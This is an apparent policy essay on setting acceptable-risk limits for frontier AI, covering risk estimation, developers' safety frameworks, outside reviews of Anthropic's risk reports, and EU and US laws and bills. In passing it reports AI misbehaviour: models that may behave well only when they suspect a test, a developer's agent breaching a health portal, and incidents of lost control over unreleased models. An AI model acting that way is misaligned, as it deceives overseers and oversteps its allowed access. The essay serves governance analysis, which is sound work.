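A developer that works to a fixed limit has to estimate how much harm its own model is likely to cause, though it doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat severe risks as intolerable. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Most of the companies that published frameworks chose capabilities.

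### The case for a limit on risk

A limit on risk takes account of attackers and defences, which a capability threshold leaves out. Koessler and colleagues also point out that very different risks can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Suppose a developer's threshold for cyberattacks allows 50 expected deaths a year, while its threshold for biological weapons allows two. The developer should probably spend more of its safety budget on cyberattacks, but it would not notice the mismatch if it looked only at capabilities. It would need only the risk estimates to see this, not a limit.

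The limit matters because the developer sets it before seeing the results. A company that has spent a year and a lot of money on a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how xAI, the developer of Grok, put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but outsiders could notice it only because the draft was specific.

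A regulator could also set a risk limit without telling developers which safeguards to use, so the rule would not become obsolete when someone invented better safeguards. But the regulator would need enough expertise to check the developers' risk estimates, and might have to make its own.

### How to build an estimate

A risk estimate starts with a threat scenario, which is a specific way that a particular kind of person could use the model to cause harm. For example, a small group might want to start an epidemic with a known pathogen. Koessler and colleagues mention a way to divide this task into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. For each stage, an analyst estimates the chance that a group that reaches it will complete it, with and without the model's help.

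| Stage | Chance of success without the model | With the model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 50% | 80% |
| Acquisition | 10% | 12.5% |
| Magnification | 10% | 20% |
| Formulation | 10% | 20% |
| Release | 20% | 25% |
| All five | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The model at most doubles the chance of success at any stage, but it makes the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed. A developer that tested each stage separately and saw only modest help could easily underestimate the danger.

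The analyst then needs the number of groups that try. If 20 try each year, the yearly risk of a successful attack is about 0.2% without the model and 2% with it. (The model might also encourage more groups to try, which this example ignores.) If safeguards deny the model's help to 18 of the 20 groups, the risk is 18 × 1/10,000 + 2 × 1/1,000, or 0.38%. Finally, the analyst estimates the harm. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, expected deaths are 20 a year without the model, 200 with the model unguarded and 38 with safeguards.

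Suppose the limit allows the model to raise the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points. The guarded model raises it by 0.18 points and fails. If the safeguards stopped 19 groups instead of 18, the rise would be 0.09 points and the model would pass. The decision therefore depends on whether the safeguards stop 90% or 95% of serious attackers. A developer can't measure that directly, because it has few serious attackers to observe and may not recognise the ones who succeed.

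The errors also multiply. If each of the five figures for the model's help is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, some of them cancel and the combined chance is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But one mistake can affect every stage. If the testers were much more skilled than real attackers, for example, all five figures might be double their true values, which would make the combined chance 32 times too high.

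Nobody has all the information needed to improve these figures. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many groups are trying to build weapons and how capable those groups are.

An estimate also covers only the scenarios someone thought of. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. The sum of a developer's estimates is therefore better read as the risk from known scenarios than as the total risk.

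### What the limit should cover

A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer can reasonably object that it cannot foresee or prevent everything that follows from a release. Koessler and colleagues would address this by restricting which harms count, for example to those that come directly from developing, releasing or using the model. Under that rule, a terrorist attack carried out with the model's help would count, but harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI would not.

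The number of scenarios under each limit matters too. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They now allow 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the old total of 90. A limit for each AI scenario would likewise have to be a share of a total allowance.

Whoever sets the limit must also choose the period over which to count harm. Twelve months would fit a company's yearly planning, but building a biological weapon can take several years, so any deaths it caused might come after the period ended.

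For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk. They would state that increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Loss of control over AI has no pre-AI level to subtract, so the limit would apply to the whole risk.

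Someone must then choose the number. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, but these precedents vary so widely that a developer could defend almost any limit by choosing the right one. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a risk of 1 in a million a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations allow 1 in 100 billion.

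Weighing harms against benefits would be more principled, and shipping regulators have tried it. They divided airlines' revenue, as a measure of aviation's benefit, by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applied the ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery can be worth much more to the world than to the company whose model helped make it.

### A forecast of AI-enabled epidemics

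In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the risk of epidemics caused by people, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. If AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, the experts expected the risk to rise to 1.5%. With strong safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, they expected it to fall back to 0.4%.

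The 0.3% risk existed before AI reached that level, so a limit on AI would have to apply to the rise above it. Without the safeguards and screening, the rise is 1.2 percentage points, or about 1 in 80 a year. Extending HSE's criterion for large accidents with a slope of 1 gives a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for 100,000 deaths. The forecast rise is about 120,000 times that limit, though the comparison is unfair in that HSE's criterion applies to a single industrial site and the forecast covers every AI model in the world. Even if the experts overestimated the rise a thousandfold and one developer accounted for only a hundredth of it, that developer's risk would still be slightly above the limit.

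A rough estimate can therefore show whether the risk exceeds the limit when the two are far apart. It can't do so in the scenario with safeguards and screening, where the risk rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone can reliably distinguish a 0.3% chance from a 0.4% chance, so the experts' answers are weak evidence either that some extra risk would remain or that it would be negligible.

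Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of similar epidemics either. The experts' forecasts of AI progress in the same survey were easier to check. Most did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. That error is a reason to distrust forecasts that depend on both AI progress and epidemics, though the experts may still be right about epidemics, which are their field.

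### What developers' frameworks commit them to

Developers could start with crude figures and improve them, but their frameworks contain very few figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

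Defining a risk tolerance was one of the companies' weakest areas. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Some companies describe the outcomes they want to prevent quite clearly. xAI, for example, refers to misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. But no company states what probability of such an outcome it would accept, so readers can't tell whether a 1 in 100 chance of those deaths would stop a release. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models because it considered its thresholds for them exploratory.

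The frameworks also lack a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to talk a model out of its rules. None shows in advance that a model which reaches a capability threshold, with the required safeguards in place, would stay below an acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend linking capability thresholds to risk in this way, so most companies have adopted the capability thresholds in their proposal but not the link to risk that is meant to justify them.

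SaferAI's researchers graded companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so a careless company that promised a lot would score better than a careful one that published little. The standard was deliberately ambitious. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which has since been rewritten. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The low marks show that the companies made few commitments an outsider could hold them to, but they do not prove that the models are dangerous.

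A company that adopted the best practices from across the 12 frameworks would score 54% overall, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. Developers could quickly improve their governance by copying one another, but they have much less to copy on risk estimates.

### Anthropic's estimates in words

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report after these grades. The report covers the dangers of misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic makes a chain of claims and describes the likelihood of most of them in words. For instance, it considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they do, it thinks its precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

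Readers can interpret these words differently. If every unprevented case ended in catastrophe, a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75% would estimate the risk at 1% × 25%, or 0.25%. Another who took them to mean 5% and 55% would estimate it at 5% × 45%, or 2.25%. Both readings fit the words, but the second estimate is nine times the first, and only the first would meet a limit of 1%.

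The chain of claims is still useful, because critics can see which claims to examine. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four narrower arguments, none of which supports more than "unlikely" by itself. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Four moderate arguments can make a strong case together if they would fail for different reasons. However, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could undermine at least two of the four arguments, since Anthropic tested its earlier models in similar ways.

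Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The public can tell from this that the risk rose, but not whether Anthropic thinks it rose by a fifth or tenfold, or how much further it could rise before the company would stop.

### What outside reviewers could check

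METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. It found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was "very low" (METR, 2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

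A regulator with a fixed limit should worry about this kind of agreement. If the risk is low because a model cannot do much damage, the conclusion no longer applies when a more capable model arrives. A method that would probably produce a "low" rating whether or not the risk was low provides little evidence about the next model.

The October review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions during its checks. METR had much greater access for the work it published in November. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move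 faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public could not check the reasoning behind them.

METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk was low. This is a problem for the argument that developers should rely on capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure. That may be true of biological knowledge, which can be tested, but it is hard to measure how much a model speeds up a whole company's research. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

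### Do limits reward low estimates?

A limit gives a developer a reason to underestimate risk. If a model may go on sale at a risk of 0.1% but not at 0.2%, the company's analysts have a strong incentive to find 0.1%, and the estimates are uncertain enough that they could do so without lying. In the epidemic example, an analyst could halve the estimated risk by assuming that 10 groups a year would try instead of 20, and nobody outside an intelligence agency could show that this was wrong. The resulting figure would look more scientific than a rating of "low" but would be no better founded.

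The reply is that every developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes the level down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company releasing a model that raises the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. If the company refused to calculate the figure, the risk would still exist, but the board, the government and the public would be unable to object to it.

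This reply is a better argument for making and publishing estimates than for a strict limit. A published estimate of 0.1% lets a critic ask why the developer assumed ten groups. Once 0.1% is also the legal maximum, the developer has more to lose by answering candidly. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. A company that crossed a threshold might have to run more extensive tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could then have the power to veto the release.

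That compromise loses part of a limit's appeal, because a company that may overrule its own limit can explain away an inconvenient result much as it could without a limit. The compromise works better if the company must publish the estimate and its reasons for going ahead, and if someone outside the company can veto the decision.

Regulators can also make estimates harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that none of them knows which answer would bring the total below the limit. Independent assessors would help more, especially if the developer could not choose them. A government could also supply its own figure or range for the number of attackers and require every developer to use it. Even if the figure were wrong, no company could adjust it to suit a release, and the results would be easier to compare.

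### What would make the estimates good enough?

A tenfold safety margin seems about right for nuclear reactors, but estimates of some frontier risks could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. With a margin that large, a model would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year only if its estimated risk were below 1 in a million a year.

More data would allow a smaller margin. Catastrophes are too rare to count, but developers could count near misses and small-scale harms. They could report how many users tried to get help with weapons, how far the most successful ones got, and how often hired testers defeated the safeguards. Forecasters could then predict those numbers for the next model. Accurate predictions would not prove that they could predict an epidemic, but a forecaster who was wrong by a factor of 50 about failed attempts would deserve little trust about successful ones.

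Developers also need to check safeguards in daily use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August report that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Even a laboratory test showing that the filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests could have missed this, because the filters worked but nobody had applied them to the chats. A risk estimate should therefore include the share of use that each safeguard covers, which a company can measure from its own records.

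Within a few years, estimates of misuse risk could be good enough to compare with a fixed limit, at least for risks that are not close to it. Loss of control is harder to estimate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says the science of this risk is so immature that nobody can confidently put a bound on it even a few months ahead. AI might suddenly accelerate its own development, and models may score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to do well on such tests.

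Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' current claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She would therefore put less effort into auditing those claims and more into producing evidence, which companies and outside investigators should publish as fully as possible. Other developers could then repeat the work on their own models, and scientists who do not profit from faster progress could dispute the conclusions. She accepts that companies will have to withhold some commercial secrets, but the November redactions show how much they can withhold on those grounds.

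Until that evidence exists, the most credible way to show that a model is below a limit on loss-of-control risk is to show that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This requires good capability tests and some confidence that the model is not hiding what it can do, but not an estimate of the probability that it is misaligned. A regulator with a strict limit would currently have to refuse permission for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because the developer could not show that the risk was low enough.

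## Which standard AI laws and bills apply, and who sets it

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Most require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Several American bills would give the government more power, but leave the acceptable level of risk undefined or make it depend on a model's benefits.

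### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, and for frontier models. For high-risk uses, Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to ensure that the remaining risk is judged acceptable. The article sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and in most cases the provider makes the first judgement.

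"Technically feasible" sounds stricter than "reasonably practicable", because a precaution can be feasible even if it costs far more than it is worth. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate through design, development or better technical information, so providers can probably still consider cost. The Act also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which here seems to mean accepted technical practice. The rules for high-risk systems therefore combine elements of all three standards, and providers have to decide for themselves what to do when they conflict.

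The Act originally scheduled these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most systems. A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because some people ask it medical questions, so Article 9 may never apply to the flawed chatbot.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Their developers must test them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. None of these duties has a numerical limit, and it is not always clear which incidents developers must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in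 June. LawAI thinks this legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter comes closer to a fixed limit than any American law does. A developer that signs must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on capabilities, and explain which tiers it considers acceptable and why. It must allow a safety margin, and it must not go ahead with a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. Because each developer decides which risks are acceptable, two companies could sign the code and accept very different ones, though the AI Office can question their reasoning.

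The code also calls for state-of-the-art methods in several places, which it defines as those at the forefront of research and technology, beyond what most developers do. A company that only ran the same tests as its rivals could therefore fail to meet this standard.

The code allows comparisons with other models in two places. A developer can do less testing if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full risk assessment, and if it knows enough about the other model to compare them. This is similar to the French rail principle GAMAB, because the baseline must be a model with an acceptable record, not just any model on the market.

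The other comparison is in the code's commitment to secure models against theft, which does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense for misuse, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than the free one. It also lets a single company lower the security required of others by publishing a very capable model, even if publishing it was unsafe.

### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

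California came close to forbidding a level of risk in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so courts would probably have had to weigh risks against precautions, as Judge Hand did in the barge case.

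SB 53, which California passed a year later, dropped this prohibition. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report safety incidents to the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this approach "trust but verify" and reports that New York's RAISE Act aligns directly with it.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required outside audits. Negotiations with the governor removed both requirements. KPMG says the changes were designed to match many provisions of California's law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

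Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers have until 2028 to comply with its framework and audit requirements.

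An auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer has kept to its own standards. The audit could catch a lapse like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats, if the company had promised in its framework to filter them. It would not catch a developer that had promised too little. A developer that promises to block 99% of dangerous requests and blocks 97% has broken its promise, while one that promises "appropriate safeguards" and blocks 60% may well have kept its promise.

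The figures in these laws are not limits on risk. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage from a single incident. This definition determines which dangers a developer's framework must cover, but doesn't limit how probable such an incident may be.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus on this model, in which the law requires developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The consensus is about procedure and was probably easier to reach because legislators did not have to agree on how much risk is too much.

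### A federal bill that weighs risk against benefit

The most detailed federal proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he says he wants regulation to keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation.

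The bill's central phrase is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches such a level when its safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This differs from all three standards because it does not compare the developer with its rivals, set a fixed limit, or weigh the benefit of another precaution against its cost.

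Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will bring $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes under the bill's definition. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion a year, 50 times its cost. Both the Hand formula and the test of gross disproportion would therefore require the safeguard, but the bill's definition would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

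The definition also permits more risk as models become more useful, whereas HSE, Britain's safety regulator, would not normally allow risk above its upper limit, whatever the benefits. Under the definition, a verifier would have to estimate a model's total benefits as well as its risks, so a developer could pass by being optimistic about either.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter than several developers' own frameworks on one point. It excludes risks from information that is already available in much the same form, but only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data), such as a textbook. A developer could not rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot provides the same information. For weapons, however, the bill covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a free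 model is publicly available. The exclusion suggests that Congress would not have meant this, but clearer drafting would prevent the argument.

### Who decides under the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Each large developer would choose its own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities within those requirements. It would also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed its framework.

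The largest developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would face a harder test. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and could recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough.

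This goes well beyond Illinois's audits, because the verifier can find a developer too dangerous even if it kept every promise. The weak point is that the developer chooses the verifier. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, so developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this by setting rules on conflicts of interest and requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Victims could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent.

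It is also not entirely clear what happens to a developer that fails to reach an acceptable level of mitigation. The bill's verification section sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing reports or misleading the government, but it does not list this failure as a violation. The Commerce Department's regulations would, however, specify when corrections become mandatory.

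*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, lists an emergency power alongside the ordinary penalties. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of an incident above the thresholds for deaths or damage. Read literally, the secretary could stop a model with a material chance of causing a disaster in five years' time, because the risk exists now. A developer would certainly argue that "imminent" means the disaster itself must be close, and the bill puts no number on "material" to help a court decide.

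### The Senate's duty of care

Senators have discussed a standard closer to negligence law. Rozen (2026) reported on 11 September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that a draft would create a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. They would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

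A duty of care in a statute could apply before anyone is hurt, which ordinary negligence law rarely does. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. That would resemble Britain's rule that employers must prove they could not reasonably have done more. But the negotiators had published no text, as *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) pointed out, and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Without a text, nobody can say whether "reasonable" would mean what other developers do or what a careful regulator would demand.

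### What the companies have proposed

In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The main difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment.

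The bill Anthropic later circulated in Congress was more cautious than its June proposal sounded. The Next Web reported in October that the leaked text would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the bill's wording on overriding state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

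Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, but under Anthropic's leaked bill, the government would first have to persuade a judge. When the evidence is as ambiguous as METR found it at Anthropic, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. Even with the same definition of acceptable risk, a rule would let most uncertain models through if the government had to prove danger, and stop most of them if the developer had to prove safety.

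Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA have also made a voluntary agreement with the White House, signed by their heads or senior executives. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories accepted on 29 September: internal monitoring of models, a separate internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

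The accord sets no level of acceptable risk, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so it is essentially an industry-practice standard. It could still have legal effects, because a court could consult this short document, signed by the leading companies, to learn what careful developers do. For example, a developer without an outside auditor would find it harder to argue that no other developer had one.

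### Who should set the standard

These laws and proposals differ more in who decides than in what they ask the decision-maker to apply.

| Law or proposal | Who chooses the acceptable level | Who checks | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developer, with reasons | AI Office | European Commission |
| California and New York | Developer | State officials | No dedicated power |
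| Illinois | Developer | Outside auditor | No dedicated power |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier, under a statutory definition | The same verifier | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| Senate draft | Undecided | Undecided | Federal government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Not reported | Unlicensed evaluators | A court, at the government's request |
| White House accord | Developers | Internal and outside auditors, board committee | Nobody outside the company |

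On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, which don't often campaign together. They argued that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal law that states could add to but not weaken.

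Their strongest argument is the conflict of interest. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts that the deepest technical expertise is inside the companies and should inform the rules, but objects to letting those who might benefit from weak oversight write them. It also says that developers have gone back on safety commitments over the past year. Anthropic's rewriting of its pause commitment and xAI's removal of thresholds from its final framework are the kind of changes ARI means, whatever the companies' reasons were.

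Others favour government control. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that the United States has long regulated products that can affect Americans' health and safety before their release, and that frontier models should go through mandatory vetting too. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles, including mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). She has also said that scientists at the national laboratories should test the most powerful models, which would make the government less dependent on the companies' own results.

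Defenders of a lighter approach worry that a government standard would soon be out of date. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for institutions that can update standards as evidence changes, and warns against rules that would lock today's industry structure into law. A requirement that only three companies can afford to meet would protect those three from competition. But the company's *Advancing AI Safety Through State and Federal Action* says the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state can fully match its expertise and resources.

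Developers can rewrite a framework faster than a regulator can rewrite a rule. A company that can strengthen its limits within a week can also weaken them just as quickly, and it is most likely to want to do so just before a release. Government standards change more slowly and can stay too lax for years, as Britain's 90-decibel noise code did.

People also disagree about which government should decide. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for a single federal law that overrides state laws, because he thinks a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. So far, the states with frontier AI laws have mostly copied one another, though his complaint would be reasonable if each state set a different threshold. If a federal law overrode the state laws and let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, no public authority in the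 country could set a stricter limit.

The remaining option is for courts to set the standard. On the day Cantwell published her principles, a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Judges do not have to predict which safeguards will work, and companies cannot lobby juries. Lawsuits work well for the harms that chatbots cause fairly often, because developers learn something from each case about what the law requires. They are a poor fit for catastrophes, because the first case would come after the disaster, and a developer that caused a trillion dollars of damage could pay for very little of it.

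The coalition's letter says who should set the standard but leaves open the harder question of how much risk it should allow. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would base federal standards on best industry practice, government analysis and independent expertise. If the government's own analysis is thin, industry practice will dominate, and officials will turn the companies' habits into law. This happened to some extent with HSE's good practice, even though HSE had far more experience of factories than any government has of frontier models.

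A sensible division of responsibility would follow the one British courts drew for doctors in *Montgomery*. Developers and evaluators would have a large say in how to test models, but a legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, would decide how much risk the public should bear. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this division. Congress would set the principle that benefits must outweigh risks, but private verifiers would decide what it means in practice.

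### Where the bills stand

Congress has made little progress on any of this. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The talks on a duty of care had stalled by 29 September, the day the companies signed their accord. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said it could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

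Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Members of the new Congress have shown more support for strict rules. But President Trump could veto such rules, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the possible veto to favour a light-touch law. For now, the binding American rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models come from the states and mainly require each developer to do what it has promised.

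## The three standards applied to a consumer chatbot

California's law on catastrophic AI risk covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It does not apply when a chatbot gives a bad answer to one user who is at risk of suicide, so the developer's liability depends on ordinary negligence and product liability law. There are already data and lawsuits about this kind of harm, but not about AI catastrophes.

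### What the figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 1.2 million people a week, out of roughly 800 million users. At the same rate, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million such people.

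The estimate is rough because such conversations are rare. Suppose a detector flags every at-risk user but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 800 million users, it would flag 1.2 million people correctly and about 8 million wrongly. OpenAI accepts some false alarms for this reason, and warns that its estimates may change considerably.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader checked the replies against the company's own description of good behaviour. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied in 77% of cases and the October version in 91%, so failures fell by about three-fifths. Clinicians judged that the October version gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model.

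OpenAI tested conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to all of those 1.2 million people. A reply can also fail the test without hurting anyone. For ordinary use, the company reported that the rate of bad replies had fallen by 65%, but it didn't report the rate itself. Assuming one reply per person each week, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would still leave about 42,000 people a week with a bad reply, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave about 4,200.

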